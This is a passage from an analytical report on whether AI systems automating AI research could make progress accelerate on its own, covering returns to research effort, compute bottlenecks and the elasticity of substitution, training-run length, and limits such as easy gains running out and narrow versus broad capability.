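Research can keep accelerating despite a bottleneck if the bottleneck shrinks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and colleagues in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could lead to an intelligence explosion, even though some tasks are hard to automate. In the sequence formula, if the share of work that only people can do fell from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 to 20 to 40 times. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they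 have no empirical data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

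## Diminishing returns and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Even if AI systems could do every research task, AI progress would not necessarily accelerate. A company might run millions of AI researchers and still progress more slowly each year, because the remaining problems got harder faster than the workforce grew. The argument for self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs four premises:

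1. AI systems can do all the research that people do now.
2. Better algorithms give a company more AI researchers, or better ones, on the same chips.
3. The added research effort outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.
4. Nothing else holds research back, such as a shortage of compute for experiments or the time it takes to train each model.

In late 2026, people still chose nearly all research directions, so AI research was not yet fully automated. Most quantitative studies assume full automation and examine whether the added research effort would outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. The answer depends partly on how many additional researchers a better algorithm is equivalent to.

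### How many researchers a better algorithm is worth

Some algorithmic advances reduce the compute needed to run trained models. If an AI researcher takes half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many, so AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency.

Other advances make models cheaper to train, so the company gets a more capable model instead of more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to efficiency here too, but they call the assumption potentially questionable. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain why in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. We have very little data on whether making AI systems twice as smart helps research as much as running twice as many of them. They note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve little.

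There is some evidence for the assumption that training efficiency and running efficiency improve at similar rates, at least in image recognition. In their 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that the efficiency of training image-recognition models doubled every 16 months, and the efficiency of running them doubled every 15 months.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite research from 2023 which implies that one more ECI point is worth running about 16% to 35% more copies of a model. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so it would be worth running two to four times as many copies. That is at least as much as the assumption requires, but the 2023 work predates AI agents that could do much research, and it combines results from different tasks and models.

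### When growth accelerates

The research equation makes new efficiency per year equal to L^λ × A^(1−β). If AI systems do all the research and their labour grows in proportion to A, we can replace L with A (leaving out a constant). Dividing by A then gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

This is the formula for the talent loop with ψ set to one. As A rises, growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, holds steady if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. Economists write the ratio λ/β as r, the returns to research effort, so progress accelerates when r is greater than one.

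When λ is one, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling efficiency requires multiplying cumulative effort by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, so each doubling takes 1.59 times as much research as the one before. But the AI workforce is now twice as large, so it finishes in about 79% of the time the previous doubling took.

If r is 0.7, cumulative effort has to grow 2.69-fold for each doubling. Even with a workforce twice as large, each doubling then takes 1.35 times as long as the previous one, so progress slows. The table assumes that λ is one and that the first doubling takes four months.

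| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | About 18 years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | About 25 months |
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 0.79 times | About 17 months |
| 1.9 | 1.44 times | 0.72 times | About 14 months |

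Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below one. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, efficiency would rise about 30-fold in the first year.

While r determines whether growth accelerates, λ affects how quickly. Chan and colleagues use averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which make r about 1.4, and find that each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress increases tenfold in about 17 months. With the same r but a λ of 0.5, each doubling would take 91% as long as the last, and the tenfold increase would take about 44 months. A λ above one is hard to believe, so the increase would probably take longer than 17 months even if r is right.

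The threshold of one also depends on AI labour growing in proportion to efficiency. If a doubling of efficiency increased AI labour by only 50%, r would have to exceed about 1.7.

### Estimates from other industries

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. When the technology improves at a steady rate, effort grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, so the ratio of the two rates equals λ/β. If efficiency doubled every year and research effort every 18 months, r would be 1.5.

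Nicholas Bloom, Charles I. Jones and colleagues used this kind of calculation in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), which found that steady progress in other industries has taken more and more research. For example, doubling transistor density every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

This result does not show that r is below one, though people often cite it as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Over those four decades, density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r for semiconductors was about 5. Davidson estimates that r was about 7 for computer hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. He and Eth think these estimates may be somewhat too high, because factories also became cheaper to run as they grew and their workers gained experience.

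The figures in Bloom and colleagues' study imply an r of only about a third for the American economy as a whole. "Ideas are getting harder to find" means that β is positive, which is compatible with an r of 5 or 0.3. Self-sustaining acceleration also depends on where the research effort comes from. Semiconductor research had a very high r but did not accelerate by itself, because better chips did not turn into more chip researchers, and companies had to hire them.

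Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, adjusted for wages, so their measure includes equipment as well as people. In the argument about AI, only labour grows while the stock of chips stays fixed. As Chan and colleagues note, this makes the relevant r lower than it would be if all inputs grew together.

### Estimates for software and AI

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls the ratio of growth rates the "naive" method and compares it with three others. Linear regression fits the research equation to yearly data. Maximum likelihood estimation also allows for random fluctuations and sudden jumps, but it needs a lot of data. Bayesian estimation can work with much less, because it starts with a range of plausible values and adjusts them to fit the available data.

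Computer chess has some of the best data. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, have updated it frequently, so Erdil and colleagues could compare versions from 2013 to 2024 and measure how much less computing a new one needed to play as well as an old one. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a neural network. Their central estimate of r was about 0.8, slightly too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

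Their estimates for other kinds of software were higher. The central values were 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best solution to problems such as scheduling), 1.4 for image recognition (with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles known as satisfiability problems.

Economic models already use these figures. For example, *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and its economic effects, uses a default value of 1.25 for software, with about a tenfold range of uncertainty in one of the underlying parameters. Much of the plausible range lies below one, which is easy to miss when the default is slightly above it.

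Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition because it uses deep learning, as leading AI systems do. They also make a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. The ratio of these growth rates suggests an r of 4, though Eth and Davidson warn that this estimate is especially uncertain.

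They then adjust r upwards for gains that these estimates leave out. Methods for improving a model after its initial training might double r, and new capabilities that efficiency does not capture might double it again. This gives them a best guess of 1 to 4. However, counting more progress raises r only if the research behind it grew no faster than the research already counted. Before the early 2020s, few people worked on improving language models after their initial training, so this research probably grew very fast. I therefore think the adjustment is too generous.

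Eth and Davidson finally reduce their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power would stay fixed. This range is more relevant to self-sustaining acceleration than the better-known range of 1 to 4, and the threshold falls near the middle of it on a logarithmic scale.

Ho and Whitfill later estimated r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. They used published papers in each field as a proxy for research effort and took the rate of efficiency growth from existing estimates. Their central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Only the 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above one. The other two run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71.

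Most of the central estimates for AI are above one, which makes acceleration after full automation a serious possibility. But the estimates come from overlapping groups of researchers using similar methods, so a shared error could bias them all in the same direction.

### Why the estimates could be wrong

The data are very thin. For image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for efficiency rather than yearly figures. They had to assume that efficiency grew steadily, although the arrival of reasoning models may have sped up that growth. With so little data, the initial assumptions about plausible values can strongly influence the result.

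Erdil and colleagues propose a basic test for any measure of research effort: whether it explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. The available measures often fail. Research effort surely matters, so the failure probably reflects poor measurement or too few data. But if the data can't show that effort has any effect, they can hardly show whether r is 0.8 or 1.4.

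It is also unclear whose effort to count. Language models use residual connections, which pass information around layers of a network and were developed for image recognition. Counting only papers on language leaves out that work, but counting all papers on image recognition includes many that never helped language models. The choice changes r if research effort in the two fields grew at different rates. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, adding academics to a measure based on company staff would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r.

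Measuring efficiency as a residual can also hide how much the gains from better algorithms depend on growing compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only as long as its training compute keeps growing. The historical record would then look the same as if algorithms worked equally well at every scale, but capability would soon stop improving if compute stopped growing.

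Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason for optimism about progress with fixed compute. Companies may have developed methods for very large models because they expected more chips. If they had to work with the chips they already owned, they could look for methods that suited smaller training runs, as many academic laboratories do. Past data can't show how well this would work, because leading companies haven't had to try it for long.

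Because staff and compute grow together, estimates of r also depend on whether compute is counted as a research input. Ho and Whitfill's technical appendix estimates that after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's staff grew by about 0.85 a year in logarithmic units, its compute by 1.3 and its efficiency by 1.1. If staff were the only research input, r would be 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. But Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of the effect of research effort, so effort as a whole grew by about 1.15 a year, and r is about 0.96.

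For the same company over the same years, the estimate of r is therefore above or below one depending on whether compute counts as an input. The 0.96 estimate also assumes that compute and labour grow together, so it does not settle whether automated research could sustain its own acceleration. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if only labour could grow, their estimates should be divided by three, which would put them all below one, though Whitfill and Wu could not establish how easily labour can replace compute.

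Estimates of r could be too low because of what they omit. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates leave out progress after the initial training, and that a more capable AI researcher may contribute much more than several weaker ones, since it might solve a problem that any number of them would miss. I therefore rely less on 0.96 than on the broader finding that r could plausibly be above or below one.

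### Why r is likely to fall

Even if r is well above one today, it might not stay there until AI systems can do all the research. There must be some limit to what algorithms can achieve on a fixed set of chips, and r approaches zero near that limit. Some components may reach their limits early. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that already runs at 50% efficiency, which can become at most twice as efficient.

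Growing compute may also have kept r high in the past. Eth and Davidson point out that each increase in scale let researchers look for algorithms that nobody had been able to try before, which gave them new discoveries that were easy to make. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have to keep searching at the same scale, and returns could diminish faster than they have in the past.

For the same reason, Eth and Davidson think acceleration is more likely if full automation comes soon, while more of the available improvements are still left to find. The argument works only if r declines as research progresses. An unexpected approach to building AI could raise r again by opening up a new set of easy discoveries.

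### What partial automation would require

AI systems do not have to do all the research for progress to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition, which also covers research that people and AI systems do together:

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Each of the three factors is an elasticity or a ratio of elasticities. Multiplied together, the last two give the extra research effort a company gets from a 1% gain in efficiency, through more capable AI systems. Multiplying this by r shows whether the extra effort is enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Under full automation, if AI labour is the only input and grows in proportion to efficiency, the last two factors multiply to one, so the condition is that r exceeds one.

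Cunningham and colleagues set r at about one because efficiency, staff and chips have each grown roughly threefold a year. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so each additional point represents the same proportional gain. They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, the slope of the relationship between compute and ECI scores. For acceleration to sustain itself, each additional ECI point must then increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

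Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the new model made its research about 15% more productive. Equivalently, research effort must double whenever efficiency doubles, since 4.5 points at just over 15% each multiply effort by about two.

The actual response appears to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. Compounded evenly over the 16 points, that is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration over this period.

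The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The gain also covers only people's work, which is one part of research effort. Under Greenblatt's rule, which gives labour an elasticity of 0.55, quadrupling labour would raise total effort only about 2.1-fold, or 5% per point. The fourfold figure also comes from the technical report on Claude Mythos Preview, so Opus 4.8's score may not be the right one to compare it with.

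On the other hand, the recent response could be much stronger than the average over all 16 points. If the first eight points added nothing to research productivity and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the response over the later period would have been about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The calculation is therefore better evidence about the past two years than about the newest models.

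If a research budget is divided efficiently, the share spent on running AI researchers also indicates how strongly total effort responds to them. The 2023 research implies that one ECI point is equivalent to 16% to 35% more AI labour. To reach the 15% threshold, AI labour would have to take about half of research spending at the top of that range and nearly all of it at the bottom.

No company has published this share, though it has probably risen quickly as researchers have come to rely on agents. Publishing the split between staff, experiments and agents would make the estimate much better, and companies should be able to do so without revealing how any model works.

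### How the threshold changes with r

The 15% threshold assumes r is about one. In this report's own calculations, the same formula gives a threshold of about 22% per ECI point if r is 0.7, 13% if it is 1.2, 10% if it is 1.5 and 8% if it is 1.9.

If r were 1.9, the top of the range of central values that Ho and Whitfill found, the estimated 9% would already be slightly above the threshold. It would be unsafe to conclude from this that self-sustaining acceleration has begun, because the two studies define research effort differently. Ho and Whitfill's range comes from counting papers, mainly as a proxy for researchers, while Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI labour and experimental compute into a single measure.

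An estimate of r that counts only researchers as research effort can attribute to them discoveries that also needed more chips, as the figures for OpenAI illustrate. It would then overstate what more AI labour could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Combining such an estimate with a fourfold gain in staff productivity assumes that research would go four times as fast even if the company had no additional compute for experiments. If effort includes compute, r is closer to one, but the gain in staff productivity also has to be scaled down.

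Cunningham and colleagues' own value of one for r is also uncertain. It uses a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples every year, which covers only the first stage of training. If efficiency across all stages grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate they cite, and effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. But effort may now be more than tripling each year, because companies are running far more AI agents, which would lower r and raise the threshold.

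## Whether a shortage of computing power would hold the loop back

Researchers learn whether a change to a model works mainly by training models with and without it, which takes compute no matter who thought of the change. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and no spare chips would therefore have many ideas it couldn't test. If extra researchers can't make up for missing compute, automation would speed up progress only until experiments were using all the available chips.

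AI systems that do research also need chips to run. If the stock of chips is fixed, every chip used to run an AI researcher is unavailable for experiments, so the AI workforce can grow without taking chips from experiments only as efficiency improves. In practice, the stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year. But acceleration is, by definition, self-sustaining only if it can continue without such growth.

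### How much compute goes to experiments

Epoch AI used press reports of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024 to estimate that the company spent roughly $5 billion on research and development compute, including about $500 million on the final training runs of models it released. Most of the other 90% went to experiments, but some paid for generating synthetic training data and for models that OpenAI never released.

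MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, disclosed similar spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in R&D compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and falls to 12.2% without that model's family. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, although companies behind the frontier would be expected to need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. Three companies are too few to explain the similarity.

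These figures show that laboratories value experiments highly when good researchers are scarce and expensive, but not how much compute a laboratory would need if researchers became almost free.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one. If σ is zero, the company needs them in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

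A standard formula combines the two inputs:

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

K is compute for experiments and L is labour. Both start at one, and their weights are equal for simplicity. When σ is one, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows the factor by which research effort grows if labour increases and compute stays fixed.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
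|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A σ below one always implies a ceiling, but the ceiling can be very high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculates that if ρ is −0.2, which corresponds to a σ of 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast.

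Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for an explosion, in the mathematical sense, in each case. If σ is above one, labour can eventually do without more compute, and an explosion requires only that r, the returns to research effort, exceed one. If σ is exactly one, r must exceed one after being multiplied by labour's share of research effort, which is why Ho and Whitfill would divide their estimates by three. If σ is below one, an explosion requires new ideas to get easier to find as research advances. If they did, a fixed human staff could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

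### What wages and chip prices reveal

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data through 2024 on DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023). Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to labour. If labour becomes ten times as expensive relative to compute and σ is one, companies will use ten times as much compute per employee, leaving the split of their spending unchanged. If σ is two, they will use 100 times as much. Compute per employee at the four companies rose much faster than the relative price of labour, and the baseline estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, with equal weights on labour and compute, a thousandfold increase in labour would multiply research effort by about 330 if compute stayed fixed.

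The baseline assumes that a given amount of compute is equally useful for research in every year. But an amount that could train several leading models in 2014 would be a tiny fraction of what a single leading model needed in 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its leading models.

This reverses the result. Chips became cheaper, but leading models grew so fast that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. A company that spends relatively more on something as it gets more expensive probably can't replace it easily, so the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. In the model σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, additional researchers would achieve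 nothing without additional experiments.

The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, so the second version can't show how companies respond when such experiments become more expensive. By contrast, Epoch AI estimated that nine times as much went to other research and development as to final training runs, though the two sources may define training differently. A constant error in the ratio would cancel out of the calculation, but the estimates from both versions could be wrong if the true ratio changed over the decade.

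Whitfill and Wu also had to estimate some wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and guess which chips each company was using. The baseline has the better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer so much. The baseline estimate is also not robust to every change in method. It is 1.49 for the years since 2020 and 2.30 for DeepMind alone, but another way of calculating compute prices gives 0.89, which is below the threshold.

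Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They think the results suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to leading models, but they say it is unclear whether experiments need to grow that way.

### Getting more from each chip

A laboratory with many researchers and few chips would use the researchers to save compute. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while people find mistakes or prepare the next run. AI researchers who worked around the clock could recover some of this time. The laboratory could also move chips from serving customers to research. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute at $4.1 billion for research and development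 and $2.7 billion for running models for customers, so moving all of the latter to research would have increased research compute by about two thirds. Each measure would provide only a one-time gain, and the second would cost the laboratory its revenue from those customers.

Choosing experiments better could save much more computing power. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, a laboratory that could always pick the successful ones in advance would find ten times as many improvements with the same chips. Better choices could not raise the number beyond that, but they could lead to more valuable improvements.

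Smaller experiments could ease a shortage of computing power. If a laboratory can predict how a method will work in its largest models by testing it in models that need a thousandth of the compute, it can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their second version, but point out that a constant advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict how methods will work in large ones. Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly bring such improvements, since researchers can already make some predictions from very small models.

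More efficient training may also reduce the compute that experiments need. Forethought argues in its report that, because better algorithms have done this in the past, experiments could keep getting faster as research advances. When efficiency doubles, a laboratory can train last year's model twice as often on the same chips. But if it has to test ideas on models as good as its latest one, it can run no more experiments than before, because the latest model has improved by the same factor. The benefit therefore depends on whether tests on models of last year's quality remain informative.

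### Gains that depend on scale

Small experiments can mislead if a method's value depends on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They replaced individual components of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to perform as well. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Even after adding published estimates for methods they had not tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

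They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the main type of language model before transformers, at several sizes. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a low standard of performance, and 29 times as efficient at a higher standard that took more compute to reach. Extrapolating to the compute used for leading models in 2023, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to early transformers increased efficiency by a factor of 352. A better division of compute between model size and training data added another factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements in their calculation together added only 2.6. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on size, account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

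Some apparent progress in algorithms may come from buying more chips. If a method is ten times as efficient as its predecessor in small models and 100 times as efficient in large ones, measured efficiency rises tenfold as a laboratory scales up, even though its methods haven't changed. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger models built with the same methods would appear to become 63% more efficient each year if compared with LSTMs, but would show no gain if compared with a standard transformer.

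If compute stopped growing, laboratories would keep the efficiency they had already gained, but this source of further gains would end at once. New methods would also be harder to find, because a method that helps only models too large for the laboratory to train would look unimpressive in every test. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) summarizes related research from the University of Chicago's XLab as showing that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

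The size of the effect is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the factor of 352 comes from extending a trend far beyond the models they trained. Better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, and the study doesn't cover reasoning models or other advances since 2023.

The study also provides some evidence that small experiments can be useful. If its extrapolation is right, a few small models were enough to show that transformers' advantage would increase with model size. A laboratory with plenty of researchers could look for the same pattern whenever it tested an idea.

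Such extrapolations can go wrong, though. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI used relatively small models to work out how a developer should divide compute between a larger model and more training data. DeepMind showed in 2022 that their advice gave too little weight to data. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later studies attributed the error to the small size of the models and to the researchers' method, which didn't count all of the models' parameters. More careful work might therefore have avoided part of the error without more compute.

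A lab with a fixed stock of chips could still run some full-sized tests. On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI could have repeated all of its final training runs in 2024 several times with the compute it used for other research and development, but it could not have tested thousands of ideas at full size.

### The time it takes to train a model

Training time could also slow progress, even if a laboratory had enough compute for all its experiments. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. If every new generation had to wait for a three-month run, there could be at most four generations a year, even if the research between runs took no time. Progress could still be fast if each generation improved greatly on the last. Training efficiency would rise a hundredfold in a year if each of the four generations used methods about 3.2 times as efficient as those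 of the one before.

Epoch AI found that the length of training runs for leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and projected that it would reach about nine months by around 2027. It expects that runs longer than that won't be worthwhile, because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods. For the same reason, runs should get shorter if progress accelerates.

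With the same chips, a one-month training run uses a third of the compute of a three-month run, so it needs methods three times as efficient to produce an equally good model. Efficiency has recently improved 3.5-fold to tenfold a year, and at that pace a threefold gain takes about six to eleven months. If research went ten times as fast, it would take about a month at most, and short runs would be much more attractive. Methods that work best at large scale would lose more from shorter runs. Running several training jobs at once doesn't avoid the problem, because each then gets fewer chips.

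A laboratory can also keep improving the same model through post-training, the later stages of training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI could improve the model through post-training instead. Scaling up post-training further would have taken time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release the model. But Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5, so a company that avoids a larger run once may not be able to keep doing so. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would limit an acceleration, and they say it is unclear how far shorter runs and repeated post-training could help.

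### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that experiments would be the best source of new evidence on such questions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare what the teams achieve, though they acknowledge that this would be expensive.

The teams would need to have very different amounts of labour. In the equal-weights example, doubling a team's labour raises research effort by 46% if σ is 2 and by 33% if it is 0.5, a difference that luck could easily hide. Ten times the labour would raise effort 4.3-fold if σ is 2 and 1.8-fold if it is 0.5. Few companies would give a randomly chosen team ten times as many researchers, but they could give it ten times as many AI agents, which Cunningham and colleagues propose as a cheaper substitute. However, agents with poor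 research taste might waste compute that better researchers would save, so the trial could underestimate what future systems would achieve.

Cutting compute would also create a large difference. In the same example, a team with a tenth of its usual compute would keep 43% of its research effort if σ is 2, but only 18% if σ is 0.5. The unused chips could go to other work during the trial.

The cheapest option that Cunningham and colleagues describe is to ask research managers how much more progress they could make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Their answers would give a first indication, but the expected gains from a doubling differ little between high and low values of σ, and experienced developers have misjudged even how AI affects their own speed.

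Any of the trials would also need a good measure of success. Counting improvements in small models would make labour look too valuable if many of those improvements failed in larger ones. A laboratory could retest a sample of promising ideas on a model close in size to its best, and record how often results from models a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of that size held up. Repeating this as its models grew would show whether experiments have to grow with them. Whitfill and Wu's estimate changes from 2.58 to −0.10 when they assume that experiments do.

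## What would limit how far an acceleration runs

AI progress could accelerate and then slow again, even with enough chips. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are likely. A spurt ends when AI no longer helps with the part of the work that limits overall progress, or when the easy improvements run out. An acceleration could also continue within AI research while other kinds of work see little benefit.

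### When AI speeds up only part of the work

Suppose a model depends on two necessary processes, each with its own efficiency, and their compute costs add up. Overall efficiency A is then given by:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both processes have an efficiency of 2, A is 1. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, A rises to only 1.8. Even if AI improves the second process without limit, A never exceeds 2, because the first process is no more efficient than before.

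The feedback loop weakens as the second process improves. At the start, a 1% improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After the tenfold improvement, another 1% raises it by only 0.09%, so each round of AI research does much less to improve the AI systems that carry out the next round. Progress then stalls until AI begins to improve the first process too. If AI also made that process ten times as efficient, A would reach 10, and progress would have come in two spurts with a pause between them.

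Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking whether a change works takes little compute, such as in making finished models cheaper to run. They expect it to help less with designing new networks, where a proper test may take a large training run. If they are right, the compute needed to test new designs is a likely limit on how far an acceleration runs.

### Ceilings and easy gains

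Some things, such as low-level chip code, have little room for improvement, whereas some methods have improved by factors of thousands. Easy gains can also run out long before a method reaches its limit.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. The robot quickly picks all the fruit up to a certain height, and people with ladders have to pick the rest. A second robot with the same reach adds almost nothing. Similarly, more agents help research only if there are easy gains left to find, so one agent may be as useful as one person working for a week, while two agents are less useful than two people.

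Cunningham and Shetty estimate, from a very loose reading of the evidence, that agents in March 2026 could advance an optimisation problem by about as much as a month of professional work. The agents then needed a stronger model, or better software around it, to get further. Each generation of models would therefore bring a one-time jump. If a new generation arrived every six months and added 10% to efficiency, agents would contribute about 21% a year, no matter how many copies the laboratory ran. Their contribution would accelerate only if the jumps got bigger or the generations arrived faster.

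The tests described earlier are consistent with this. Claude models made a fairly inefficient training program many times as fast but hardly improved the heavily optimised NanoGPT program. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ. People could still improve the NanoGPT program, however. METR's (2026) labour cost estimates imply that people could have matched Claude Opus 4.8's 1.5% gain for about $3,750, well below the $10,000 each model was allowed to spend.

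These results concern AI working alone. As The Decoder points out, researchers normally use AI as a tool, and METR described a hypothetical case in which people decide when and how to use it. A person who spots a promising approach could hand the routine work to agents, so a team might keep improving a program after agents alone had stopped making progress. A new kind of network would also make more easy gains available. The apple-picking model is therefore a better argument against sustaining an acceleration with more copies of today's agents than against acceleration in general.

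### Better at AI research but not at other work

The main feedback loop requires only that AI get better at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues call this ability narrow capability, and distinguish it from the broad capability that makes AI useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capability could accelerate while broad capability kept growing at its old pace. This would happen if algorithmic efficiency grew twice as fast but each 1% gain added only half as much broad capability as before.

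An acceleration could be limited to some fields because AI systems learn fastest where a computer can check their work quickly and cheaply. A laboratory can measure a program's speed in minutes and let a model try thousands of variations. It may take a year to learn whether a business plan or a new way of teaching children to read has worked, and the result may depend on many other things. Cunningham and colleagues think a near-term acceleration is more likely to be narrow than broad. A narrow acceleration could still include much of mathematics, games and computational chemistry, so it would have large effects outside AI companies.

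Narrow capability might not be enough even for AI research. Agents that do well on benchmarks could keep finding small optimisations without making the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar situations. But a narrow system might discover such a breakthrough while trying to raise a benchmark score. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a method that lets models learn from very few examples while in use, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

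How much intelligence can make up for slow tests depends on the problem. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, contrasts two extremes. If every possible solution is an independent random draw, AI doesn't help, because past results can't be used to predict how untested options will perform. If the problem has a hidden structure, AI could help a great deal. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate drugs. If similar molecules have similar effects, an AI system might test 50 of them and use the results to rule out most of the others. If their effects are unrelated, it would have to test the drugs one by one.

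Even in the favourable case, the company would need laboratory work and clinical trials to confirm the result. AI could design the trials better and choose more promising drugs to test, but patients would take just as long to respond. Most work in the physical world involves similar delays, which are the clearest reason to expect broad capability to lag behind narrow capability.

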